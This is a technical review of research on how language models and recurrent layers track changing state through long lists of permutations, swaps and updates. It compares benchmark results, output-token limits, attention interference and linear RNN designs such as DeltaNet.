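In Lee's streams of five-item permutations, each shuffle takes six tokens, so a context window of 262,144 tokens holds about 43,700 shuffles. When Qwen3.8-27B worked step by step, it wrote 230 to 250 tokens per shuffle. If it added 240 tokens to each shuffle's original six, the same window would hold only about 1,070 shuffles.

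The table shows the longest list that fits under three output limits, at rates that Lee measured.

| Tokens written per shuffle | Limit of 8,192 | Limit of 32,768 | Limit of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (GPT-6.2 Sol) | 744 | 2,978 | 5,957 |
| 28 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 292 | 1,170 | 2,340 |
| 240 (Qwen3.8-27B) | 34 | 136 | 273 |

The tasks also differed, so the models' behavior explains only part of this range. The first two rates come from stories with 1,000 room swaps, each moving two people, while Qwen3.8-27B had to apply arbitrary permutations of five items.

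Sonnet's reasoning grew almost in proportion to the number of swaps, from a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps to 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000. Nemotron-3-Ultra, an open model, reached its limit of 32,768 tokens on every document with 1,000 swaps and never gave an answer. That limit allowed about 33 tokens per swap, more than Sonnet used, so the task did not require a higher limit. Without answers, it is unclear whether Nemotron had lost track of the rooms.

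An output limit can therefore make a model look worse at tracking than it is. Lee gave 30 self-increment problems from StateBench to Claude Opus 5.5, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. It solved all 17 that it finished and reached the limit on the other 13. GPT-6 Sol's errors had another cause. It finished 28 of the same problems but solved only one, and it solved four when given four times the limit and more reasoning effort.

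Ordinary programs can exceed the limit too. CWM, the Meta model that Rahmani tested, writes a snapshot of the variables after every command. Its trace exceeded an 8,000-token limit on 0.8% of the 800 programs in CruxEval-O, the part of CruxEval that asks for a program's output, and on 4.1% of 723 test cases from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. CWM gave wrong answers on another 4.5% of the HumanEval cases, so the token limit accounted for almost half of its failures there.

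Nested loops are one cause. If a program goes through a string of 30 characters and, for each one, through the rest of the string, the body of the inner loop runs 465 times. Another cause is a loop over every character of a long string. Rahmani also lists a program that supposedly loops forever because it keeps adding to the list it is reading. But Python copies the relevant part of the list before this loop starts, so the real program ends. CWM probably simulated the loop incorrectly, in which case the truncation hid an ordinary mistake about Python.

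### How often to write the state

Frequent snapshots make each step easier but lengthen the trace. Rahmani rewrote the programs CWM had failed on so that their traces showed more intermediate values. This raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.4% on CruxEval-O and from 91.4% to 92% on HumanEval. Some of the rewritten programs replaced a single string operation with a loop over characters, which can push a trace past the limit. Because Rahmani rewrote only the failed programs, the test could not show whether longer traces would make CWM fail on programs it had traced correctly before.

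If the model wrote only every fourth state, a list about four times as long would fit under the same limit, but the small Transformer that Siems and colleagues fine-tuned lost accuracy when the written states were spaced out like this.

CWM already saves space by writing two dots for any variable that has not changed. A random permutation of five variables leaves only one in place on average, so the dots save little space on such shuffles. The model also has to look further back to find the value of a variable marked with dots.

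*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) trained models to skip parts of a trace. After a command such as "step over", the model predicts the state at the end of a whole function call, and with a breakpoint, it predicts the state at a chosen line. The 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands. Skipping helps when the skipped code is simple. A jump over 50 shuffles avoids writing 49 intermediate states, but the model must then compose all 50 shuffles in the forward passes that produce a single state. Errors also compound across jumps. At 90% accuracy per jump, ten jumps in a row all succeed only about 35% of the time.

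### Picking the right item among similar ones

Attention gives every available token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If the token the model needs has score s*, its weight is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j)),

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Suppose that neutral tokens score 12 below the needed one. Even 32,000 of them leave it 84% of the attention. Five close copies that score only 1 below it leave it 35%.

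In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B could find the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, the model found it at least 96% of the time in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. When the rest consisted of similar statements about various nouns, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Almost all the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code.

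Part of that loss was unavoidable because the text doesn't indicate which of the conflicting codes is correct. With two codes, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time. Tracking tasks don't have this ambiguity because the latest value is always the correct one.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models on texts that assign values to 46 categories in mixed order, for example "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". When asked for a category's latest value, the models were right 94% of the time with three assignments per category, but only 3% of the time with 300. When asked for the first value instead, they still scored 25% at 300. In 56% of the errors on the latest value, the model returned an earlier value from the right category. *Unable to Forget* (2025), which introduced the test with up to 400 updates, also attributes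 the difficulty to distinguishing the latest value from competing values, since finding it requires little search.

This is an overwrite problem, so the errors do not come from a lack of sequential depth. Larger models did not do reliably better, as size explained only 6% of the variation in scores. The weakness is not universal, though, since Claude 4.5 Opus did almost as well with the latest values as with the first ones.

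A written chain of shuffles also fills up with outdated values. After 300 shuffles, it contains 301 entries for position 3. The right one is easier to find because the current state is always the last complete line. The next shuffle is harder to find because it sits in a list of similar commands, and CWM's main error was copying the wrong command. A chain that recorded only changes would save tokens but make the current state harder to find too.

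### A ledger of 400 easy steps

Serval measured how well a model recognized earlier items and tracked a carried value in the same runs. Qwen3-8B received the rules of a ledger once, followed by 400 records, one per message. Each record had a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random token. The model had to reply with one line containing the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and the token. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a repeat instead. Its replies, including any mistakes, stayed in the history.

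Serval scored the counter, the local processing (code and sum) and the recognition of repeats separately. In 20 runs without added text, the counter was right at all 8,000 steps, and a second machine gave the same result. Only the recognition of repeats got clearly worse late in the run. After step 200, the model missed 25% of repeats from 150 steps back but only 10% from 300 steps back, so distance alone cannot explain the misses. False alarms rose from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740. The model could have been confusing a growing number of similar codes, but the prompt was also growing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more codes from that of a longer prompt.

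The counter stopped being reliable when Serval put extra text before each record:

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Errors in local processing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 20 | 0.77% of steps |
| the rules again | 6 of 8 | 0.69% |
| the codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.57% |
| irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 of 20 | 0.58% |

With the irrelevant text, 63% of all lines contained a wrong count. The rate of local errors showed no clear change, though the data don't rule out a moderate increase.

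Total prompt length is an unlikely cause. Serval added the text only to the current message, not to the history, so the prompt at step 100 had 6,668 tokens instead of 5,860. Prompts without added text grow by roughly 50 tokens per step and must exceed 20,000 tokens by step 400, yet the counter never failed in them.

A list of the codes seen so far cut recognition errors by about three quarters, but the first counter error came at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 when the added text was irrelevant. When Serval replaced the real codes with codes that never occurred in the ledger, the counter failed about as early, although the comparison was too imprecise to show that the two lists did equal harm. The layout of the added text may matter more than its content. The text separates the last count from the next reply, and the history contains no examples of a reply after such a block.

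As described earlier, a wrong number inserted into the history persisted until an exact reminder restored the true count. Serval also tested whether reminders protect the counter from irrelevant text. Over 200 steps with that text, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs without reminders, in none when a reminder gave the true count before every record, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. So the benefit did not come from the extra tokens, though the reminder's wording may have helped along with the number. A separate program supplied the true count and had in effect taken over the tracking.

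It is uncertain how far these findings apply to permutations. The main results come from one small model, compressed to about four bits per weight and run without visible reasoning. Larger models were also not consistently more reliable. Without added text, the counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, in none with 8 or 14 billion, and in two with 32 billion. Most importantly, a counter always goes up by one, so a model can maintain it by continuing an obvious pattern, whereas a shuffle changes the state differently each time. Perfect counting without added text is therefore not evidence that the same model could track five cups for 400 steps, and added text could harm cup tracking more or less than it harms counting.

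### Length without distraction

Testing whether length alone does harm is hard because something has to fill the extra space. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts of a problem at the start, the question at the end and filler in between. They checked separately whether models could recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

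Du and colleagues then hid the filler from attention, so the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The hidden tokens still counted toward the position numbers.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | 30,000 hidden tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | 30,000 hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 3 out of 50 variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
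| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Performance fell sharply on looking up and adding variables, the closest of these tasks to state tracking. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on it when 30,000 tokens of blank space separated the variables from the question. Du and colleagues could not hide text from these closed models.

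Liu disputes that hidden filler isolates the effect of length, because it creates a jump in position numbers that never occurs in training. In Liu's search task, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, but only about half the time when the same text was hidden. Blank space lowered the same model's score most on multiple-choice questions, where about 4,000 tokens of it cut the score from 59.1% to 36.0%, compared with 53.9% for hidden text and 57.5% for neutral text.

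Liu's objection weakens the strongest evidence for a pure length effect but does not refute it, because repeating a code requires no calculation and Liu did not test multiple-choice questions with longer visible text. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) supports Liu on tasks where a model handles many items in one prompt. Success rates stayed broadly similar when noise more than doubled the average length and the number of items stayed the same.

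Some of the harm from length may come from too little training at late positions. When Lee trained a small classifier to read shuffles from the internal vectors of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, errors clustered near the end of 262,140-token texts. Adding training examples from that region cut the errors from 30 to 2 in about 510,000 shuffles.

Unrelated text can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 14% fewer, and its accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 80.3%. When Qwen3-32B was tested on easier problems, its reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, but its reasoning after that answer shrank by 36%, mostly because it checked its work less. A model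 tracking a list of shuffles has to produce the states on its first pass and could catch errors on a second, so a similar drop in checking would leave more errors uncorrected.

Du and colleagues address this by having the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral 7B's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. For shuffles, the new prompt would contain only the latest state and the remaining operations. This frees context space and removes unrelated text, but it has the same weakness as the short window described earlier, because the model could not detect an error in the state.

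## How current language models do on long permutation tasks

The best current models can follow 1,000 swaps of five items without an error when allowed to reason in text before answering. Without that reasoning, a model with 27 billion parameters cannot reliably compose two permutations. Both results come from Lee's paper, released on 18 November 2026. That month, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reported that four leading models fall to chance accuracy on swap problems of moderate length. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their main tests covered mostly different models and results depend heavily on how much reasoning a model may write.

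### Two permutations at once

Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, lists of arbitrary permutations of five items and asked for the resulting state. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 3 of 100 problems with two permutations, where guessing would solve about one. It usually repeated the second permutation as its answer, which is right only if the first one changes nothing. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base solved 2 of 299 such problems. It solved 296 of 299 problems with a single permutation, but those can be solved by copying the input.

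The models probably fail here because they never learned to compose permutations in this notation in one pass. The TC0 argument does not explain this failure, since a single composition requires almost no sequential depth.

Written reasoning changed the result completely:

| Permutations in the list | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
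| Problems solved | 96 | 99 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 23 | 6 | 1 |

In the table, a problem with 64 or more permutations counts as solved only if every intermediate state is correct. One of the two failures at 64 permutations still reached the correct final state. No run hit its output limit, so the failures are tracking errors rather than truncated answers.

The errors at two and four permutations cannot be due to length. For lists of 8 or more permutations, the formula p^t fits the results best with a constant error rate of about 0.11% per permutation. At that rate, three or four errors would be expected in the 3,200 steps of the lists with 8, 16 and 32 permutations, but there were none. The chance of seeing none is about 3%. The error rate therefore probably rises with length, although this conclusion is based on only seven failed runs.

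### A thousand room swaps

Lee's second test is the story about five people who swap rooms. The documents are in Korean. The models could reason as long as their output limits allowed, but Lee told them not to run code or use tools. These are the results for 1,000 swaps:

| Model | Documents solved, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 |
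| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 |
| Replying "nobody moved" | 1 |

Gemini and Grok ran through a coding client in read-only mode, so their conditions differed somewhat from the other models'. Nemotron scored zero because of its output limit, as described earlier.

Terra placed 1.2 people correctly on average, Luna 0.8 and Qwen 0.6. Always answering "nobody moved" would have scored 1.4. With only five documents, all these averages are consistent with random guessing. Lee writes that Qwen returned the initial room assignments, but it cannot have done so every time, or it would also have scored 1.4.

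Some of the models that failed at 1,000 swaps did well on shorter documents. Terra solved all five documents with 100 swaps and all five with 300. Nemotron solved all five with 100 swaps and four of the five with 300. Luna and Qwen were already unreliable at 100 swaps, where each solved three of the five.

Five documents are too few to rank the leading models. A model with a true success rate of only 55% would still have a 5% chance of solving all five, and Sonnet missed one of its ten shorter documents. A score of five rather than four is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. A difference between five and zero is much stronger evidence, since two equally good models would produce it in at most about one in 500 comparisons. Even a 55% success rate would be impressive, because it would require an error rate of at most 0.06% per swap.

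The results for Qwen3.8-27B are not directly comparable with these. A random permutation of five items is equivalent to 2.7 swaps on average, so a list of 256 permutations contains about as much rearrangement as 700 swaps.

Lee works at Attractor Dynamics Inc. The paper proposes composing the swaps in an external register. Poor results for unaided models would favour this method, but the three perfect scores do not.

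### Swap problems in StateBench

The StateBench paper tested two kinds of pretrained model. The open models include Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter Transformer, and a version of the same size that also has recurrent layers. Both did well on write-once problems and reached about 90% on overwrite problems, with lower accuracy on longer inputs. Both stayed at chance on swap problems of every length. This agrees with Lee's finding that models fail almost immediately when they cannot reason in text, since the shortest problems contain only about ten updates, or at most three complete swaps.

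Wording strongly affected the open models' scores. The StateBench paper presents each problem in six formats: integer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people in rooms, status lights, and numbers hidden in ordinary prose. The last format imitates RULER, an established long-context test. Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems in the RULER format but close to chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet instructions. The 7-billion-parameter models also handled long inputs better in the RULER format. The main results use each model's best format, so a poor choice of format cannot explain the failure on swaps.

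The other models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had to write out the final state instead of choosing among five. They did well on write-once and overwrite problems, but on self-increment and swap problems they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Of the four leading models in the StateBench paper, only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna were also tested on Lee's room swaps. Luna did badly on both tests, so the results conflict only for Opus. GPT-6.1 Sol, which succeeded on the room swaps, is a later version of the GPT-6 Sol in StateBench.

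Input length does not explain why Opus could follow 1,000 room swaps. Lee's cost figures imply that such a document has very roughly 25,000 tokens, well within the range where StateBench scores collapse. StateBench does not require more swaps either. Its problems average between 15 and 26 tokens per update, so a 32,000-token input contains very roughly 1,200 to 2,200 updates, or 400 to 700 swaps at three updates each.

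The operations themselves differ more:

| | Lee's room swaps | StateBench swap problems |
|---|---|---|
| Items to track | 5 people | 2 to 16 variables, plus a temporary one |
| How the text gives a swap | one line with two names | three separate copying instructions |
| Other operations | none | 1 to 64 overwrites |
| Formats | one | six |

StateBench also has a format with people in rooms. To exchange David and Bob, an extra person, Taylor, goes to David's room, David goes to Bob's, and Bob goes to the room Taylor is now in. A model that recognizes this pattern can treat the three lines as one swap. Otherwise, it must also track Taylor's position. Writing out the full state takes over three times as many entries with 16 variables as with five. Overwriting a variable makes the task easier in one respect, because it removes any earlier error in that variable.

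Lee's own runs on StateBench, which include the earlier examples of output limits, provide the most direct evidence. Lee used the benchmark's prompt and public data, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens and each provider's default reasoning effort. In a second run, Lee gave the GPT models four times that limit and set their reasoning effort to high.

| Model and problem type | Solved, out of 30 | Reached the limit | Solved among those finished | Solved in the second run |
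|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, self-increment, 32K tokens | 17 | 13 | 17 of 17 | – |
| Opus 5.5, swap, 32K | 4 | 24 | 3 of 6 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol, self-increment, 32K | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Sol, swap, 32K | 0 | 4 | 0 of 26 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna, self-increment, 16K | 1 | 2 | 1 of 28 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, swap, 16K | 2 | 0 | 2 of 30 | 2 |

The StateBench token limit explains most of the conflict in the results for Opus. Opus used about 24,900 reasoning tokens on a document with 1,000 room swaps, so under that limit it would have failed on documents that it solved. It is still unknown how Opus would do on the longer swap problems if it had enough tokens. It finished six of them and got three right, but those six may have been easier than the rest.

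The limit does not explain the results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which finished nearly all the problems. Lee therefore bases the conclusion about lost state on these two models and excludes Opus's self-increment problems. Sol and Luna solved 24 to 27 of 30 problems when they could write and run code, so misunderstanding the instructions was not the main cause of their failures either.

Sol also fails on self-increment problems, for which constant depth is enough in theory. It must therefore have some other difficulty, such as skipping lines, losing its place or making arithmetic errors. This makes its low score on swaps weak evidence about its ability to compose permutations.

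The better score could come from the newer version or from the simpler wording. To find out which, someone would have to test GPT-6 Sol on Lee's room swaps and GPT-6.1 Sol on the StateBench problems, with the same effort and limit.

### Half a million tokens of cups

A third test of this kind, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026), used much longer inputs, from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. It tested 30 models on twelve tasks. In one task, the model must track balls hidden under cups as the cups are swapped, then say where the balls end up. At 512,000 tokens and medium reasoning effort, leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better on this task than simple baselines like random guessing, and sometimes did worse.

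Models that reason before answering received about 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning. If a line describing a swap takes a dozen tokens, an input of 512,000 tokens contains over 40,000 swaps, which leaves less than half a token of reasoning for each. A model therefore cannot write out the state after every swap, and has to find the few relevant swaps or compose long stretches of swaps inside its layers. In one example with a shorter input, a Qwen model worked through the list line by line and ran out of tokens at swap 817.

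Yen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 brought no further gain. They conclude that more thinking is not enough. This conclusion is too strong for the cup task, because 32,000 tokens is far too few to write out thousands of states. Their test is better evidence of what models can do when they write almost nothing for each swap, and its results agree with Lee's for immediate answers.

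### From swaps to practical work

Yen and colleagues compared scores across 23 models and found that the cup task correlated only weakly with their other eleven tasks, which suggests that permutation tasks may not predict practical ability well. Most of the other state-tracking tasks, which include following changes to real code, correlated moderately with one another. Most models did badly on the cup task, which may partly explain its weak correlation, since scores near chance differ mainly by luck.

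Models that track 1,000 swaps correctly can still fail long practical tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested six models on command-line tasks made up of successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of the tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%, although both had perfect scores on Lee's longest documents. On 29 of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, every model failed. Each segment requires many different decisions, whereas every room swap is the same simple operation.

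Sonnet passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest model, passed 74%. The share that passes all six segments is 47% for Sonnet and 16% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These figures illustrate how a modest difference per segment grows, but they do not test the formula p^t, because the 88% and 74% are geometric means, and raising them to the sixth power gives the share that passes all six segments almost by definition.

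Failure on a permutation task does not rule out practical success either. An agent at a command line can list the files again instead of remembering what it did to them, or write a short program to keep the record. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), half of GPT-5.6 Sol's early commands in longer runs on software reconstruction tasks repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for the stronger GPT-6 Astra. Some of these repeats were probably wasted effort, and others were probably sensible checks of the current state, which a model tracking cup shuffles cannot make.

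Data analysis is closer to the permutation task because later requests depend on definitions that earlier ones changed. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 68 such tasks, with 2,225 requests in total, built from public data analyses. A user might define active customers as those with ten sessions, later raise the threshold to twenty, and then ask for a result under the original definition. The agent writes Python, and its variables persist from one request to the next.

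The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48.5% of requests correctly. Accuracy across the models depended on what a request did to the state:

| Request | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Set up something new | 44.4% |
| Change an existing definition | 32.2% |
| Try an assumption for one request only | 28.5% |
| Return to an earlier version | 22.2% |

Accuracy also fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Later requests in these tasks can draw on more earlier results, so difficulty increases along the way, whereas each step in a list of shuffles is equally hard. The drop therefore reflects both harder requests and errors carried over from earlier steps.

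A model's score also depends on the software around it. On a sample of 12 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 57.0% in the standard setup and 65.6% with high reasoning effort inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### What error labels can show

Xu and colleagues attribute most wrong answers to long-horizon errors, from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi K2.6. This category covers forgetting relevant information, using the wrong version of the state, and cascade errors, in which the current step is right but its inputs are already wrong. Cascade errors were the largest group.

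A model can have a high share of cascade errors without any special weakness on long tasks, because the labels count wrong answers, not original mistakes. In the earlier calculation for 100 shuffles with a 1% error rate, a model makes one mistake on average but produces 37 wrong states. About 97% of those states would be cascade errors, even though every step was equally reliable. Fixing the first mistake would remove all the cascade errors, whatever caused it.

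The labels are reasonably consistent. Codex assigned them to 3,207 wrong answers, and people then checked two samples of 200. Those who could not see Codex's label chose the same one in 81.5% of cases, while those who could see it agreed in 89%, though the label may have influenced them. This agreement shows that people and Codex apply the definitions similarly, but it doesn't show that they have found the cause of the errors.

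Like Rahmani, who supplied the correct commands, Xu and colleagues tested a cause by intervening. They cleared GPT-5.4's Python variables once during each task while leaving the conversation intact. Tasks with low or medium accuracy in the run without a reset improved slightly, and those with high accuracy got much worse. They interpret this as a trade-off between removing corrupted variables and losing useful ones. However, some tasks scored low in the first run through bad luck and would do better in any second run, and the reverse holds for tasks that scored high. Repeating the tasks without a reset would show how much of the pattern is chance.

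Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied where agents fail as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by older models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length, which was very short for websites and longer for operating systems and databases.

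A constant error rate, like the one in the earlier survival curves, can also produce a steep drop. An agent that completes a single task 60% of the time completes five independent ones in a row only 8% of the time.

A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. Execution failures, such as planning mistakes and accumulated errors, made up 72.5%. The other 27.5% were memory limits, forgotten constraints and false assumptions, which Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute to the agent's design. This division depends heavily on the definitions. For example, misreading an instruction counts as an execution failure, but forgetting it counts as a design failure. One run can also fit several categories. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs reached a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's labels matched one person's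 more closely, at 0.84, so it may have learned that person's reading of the categories.

Labels for the step where a run went wrong have a similar problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and trace each failure to its origin. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of the 88 runs that already had a human label, Claude placed the origin before the step that people had marked as decisive. They told Claude to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, so the method somewhat favours early origins.

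A search of the raw text, which required no judgement by a model, showed that a provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system. The surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers had missed this cause entirely, and for most of these runs they had blamed a different agent.

In 72% of the failed runs, the text contained evidence against the error before the run ended, and in most of those no agent acted on it. This resembles a model that continues from a wrong state while the full list of shuffles is still in its prompt. But Wang, Wen and colleagues examined only failures. Successful runs may contain just as many early mistakes and ignored warnings, so the 72% does not show how much overlooking such evidence raises the chance of failure.

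## Recurrent layers and external registers compared with Transformers

A chain of thought supplies the sequential steps that a single pass through a Transformer lacks. Recurrent layers can also supply them by carrying a memory from one token to the next, or ordinary code outside the model can compose the shuffles. Testing such systems on the same tasks helps separate errors caused by the Transformer's design from errors that other models also make.

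### A memory updated at every token

A *recurrent layer* keeps a vector or matrix of numbers as its memory and updates it once per token. Each update starts from the result of the previous one, so a single layer performs a thousand sequential updates on a list of a thousand shuffles.

Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at every update, for example tanh, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. These updates have to run one after another, which makes training on long texts slow. *Linear* recurrent layers leave the function out:

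h_t = A_t·h_{t−1} + b_t

Here h_t is the memory after token t, A_t is the *transition matrix*, and b_t is new information from the token. Matrix multiplication is associative, so an associative scan can compute all the memories in parallel.

Such a layer's ability to track state depends on its transition matrix. Merrill and colleagues analysed two early designs, S4 and Mamba. S4 uses the same matrix A at every token, so the product over t tokens is A^t whatever shuffles the list contains. Mamba's matrix depends on the token but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the memory by a separate factor. These multiplications give the same result in any order and cannot move a number to another position. With logarithmic precision, constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both kinds of product, so a fixed number of S4 or Mamba layers has the same conditional limit on S5 as a Transformer.

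The limit disappears when the matrix depends on the token and is not diagonal, because each shuffle can then have its own permutation matrix. Merrill and colleagues changed S4 in this way and proved that one layer of the modified S4 can simulate any finite automaton. In their experiments on A5, one such layer learned every list length they tested, as did one layer of an ordinary nonlinear network. S4, Mamba and Transformers all needed more layers for longer lists, though S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than Transformers.

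### How a matrix swaps two cups

Using an unrestricted matrix for every token takes a lot of computation in a large model. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent design, reduces this by using matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and the layer computes the number β and the unit vector k from the token.

To swap positions i and j, let k = (e_i − e_j)/√2, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the memory holds (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) for cups A to E, and the shuffle swaps positions 1 and 3. Then k is (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2, and its product with the memory, kᵀh, is (1 − 3)/√2 = −√2. With β = 2, the new memory is

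h − 2k(kᵀh) = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) + (2, 0, −2, 0, 0) = (3, 2, 1, 4, 5),

which is the row CBADE. With β = 1 the result is (2, 2, 2, 4, 5). Positions 1 and 3 now both hold the average, and the memory no longer shows which cup was where.

The swap reverses the sign of the difference between the two positions and leaves everything else unchanged. Its matrix therefore has an *eigenvalue* of −1, meaning it multiplies one particular vector by −1. DeltaNet's corresponding eigenvalue is 1 − β, and the original design kept β between 0 and 1, so the eigenvalue could not be negative. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) lets β go up to 2, which requires no additional computation.

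One update of this kind can perform one swap, but most permutations of five items need more:

| Swaps needed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of permutations | 1 | 10 | 35 | 50 | 24 |

Only 11 of the 120 permutations fit into a single update. Grazzi and colleagues tested how much this matters by training DeltaNet, with β up to 2, on four versions of the S5 task:

| Input | Most swaps per token | Result |
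|---|---|---|
| Swaps only | 1 | one layer learned the task fully |
| Permutations that move up to three items | 2 | five layers generalized well to longer lists |
| Any permutation, spread over four tokens | 1 | five layers stayed accurate to about 50 permutations |
| Any permutation, one token each | 4 | accuracy on whole sequences fell to zero before length 30 |

When β could not exceed 1, even five layers generalized only slightly beyond the training length on the swaps-only task. Mamba did poorly on all four versions, with or without negative eigenvalues, as expected given its diagonal transition matrix.

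*DeltaProduct* (2025) addresses the case in the last row of the table by making several updates per token, so that one token can apply a permutation that needs several swaps. The computation per token grows in proportion to the number of updates.

### A dispute about parity

Grazzi and colleagues also proved that computing parity at every length requires eigenvalues that are negative or not real. On a long series of ones, the layer repeatedly multiplies its memory by the same matrix. If the eigenvalues are all zero or positive, the memory either settles down or keeps growing, so it does not alternate between two values as parity does.

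The StateBench paper nevertheless constructs a DeltaNet layer that computes parity with β = 1. It stores numbers to two decimal places and uses k = (−0.8, 0.6), which gives the matrix with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Each application of the matrix rounds the individual products before adding them:

| Memory before | First entry | Second entry | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.15) | 0.04 + 0.07 | 0.06 + 0.10 | (0.11, 0.16) |
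| (0.11, 0.16) | 0.04 + 0.08 | 0.05 + 0.10 | (0.12, 0.15) |

So the memory alternates forever. In exact arithmetic, the first update would produce (0.1152, 0.1536), and no later update would change that value. The two results are compatible because Grazzi and colleagues' theorem assumes multiplication without rounding.

A layer can also get around the theorem without rounding. The matrices with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (−1, 1) have only positive eigenvalues, but their product acts as a rotation that returns the state to its starting value after six applications. A layer that applies both matrices at every token can therefore compute parity exactly. This method does not work for DeltaNet with two updates per token, because Grazzi and colleagues proved that the product of two DeltaNet matrices with β up to 1 has only real, nonnegative eigenvalues.

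Experiments disagree on whether training finds the rounding solution. Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet on parity with up to 40 bits and tested it on up to 256. It scored 0.017 with β up to 1 and 1.000 with β up to 2, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the StateBench models with β up to 1 generalized perfectly on self-increment problems, which also require counting in cycles. The rounding construction shows that this result is possible in principle, but nobody has shown that the trained models rely on rounding. The larger range of β clearly helped with swaps in the StateBench experiments.

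### Code with visible and hidden operations

In the Python sessions of Siems and colleagues, the recurrent model DeltaNet with β up to 2 learned to track variables in all five training runs, while the Transformer failed. The same network with β up to 1 did not learn the task reliably. The comparison between the two DeltaNets is more informative than the one with the Transformer, because they differ only in the range of β. DeltaNet may have handled arbitrary permutations here because a Python assignment to five variables takes many tokens, which leaves room for several swaps.

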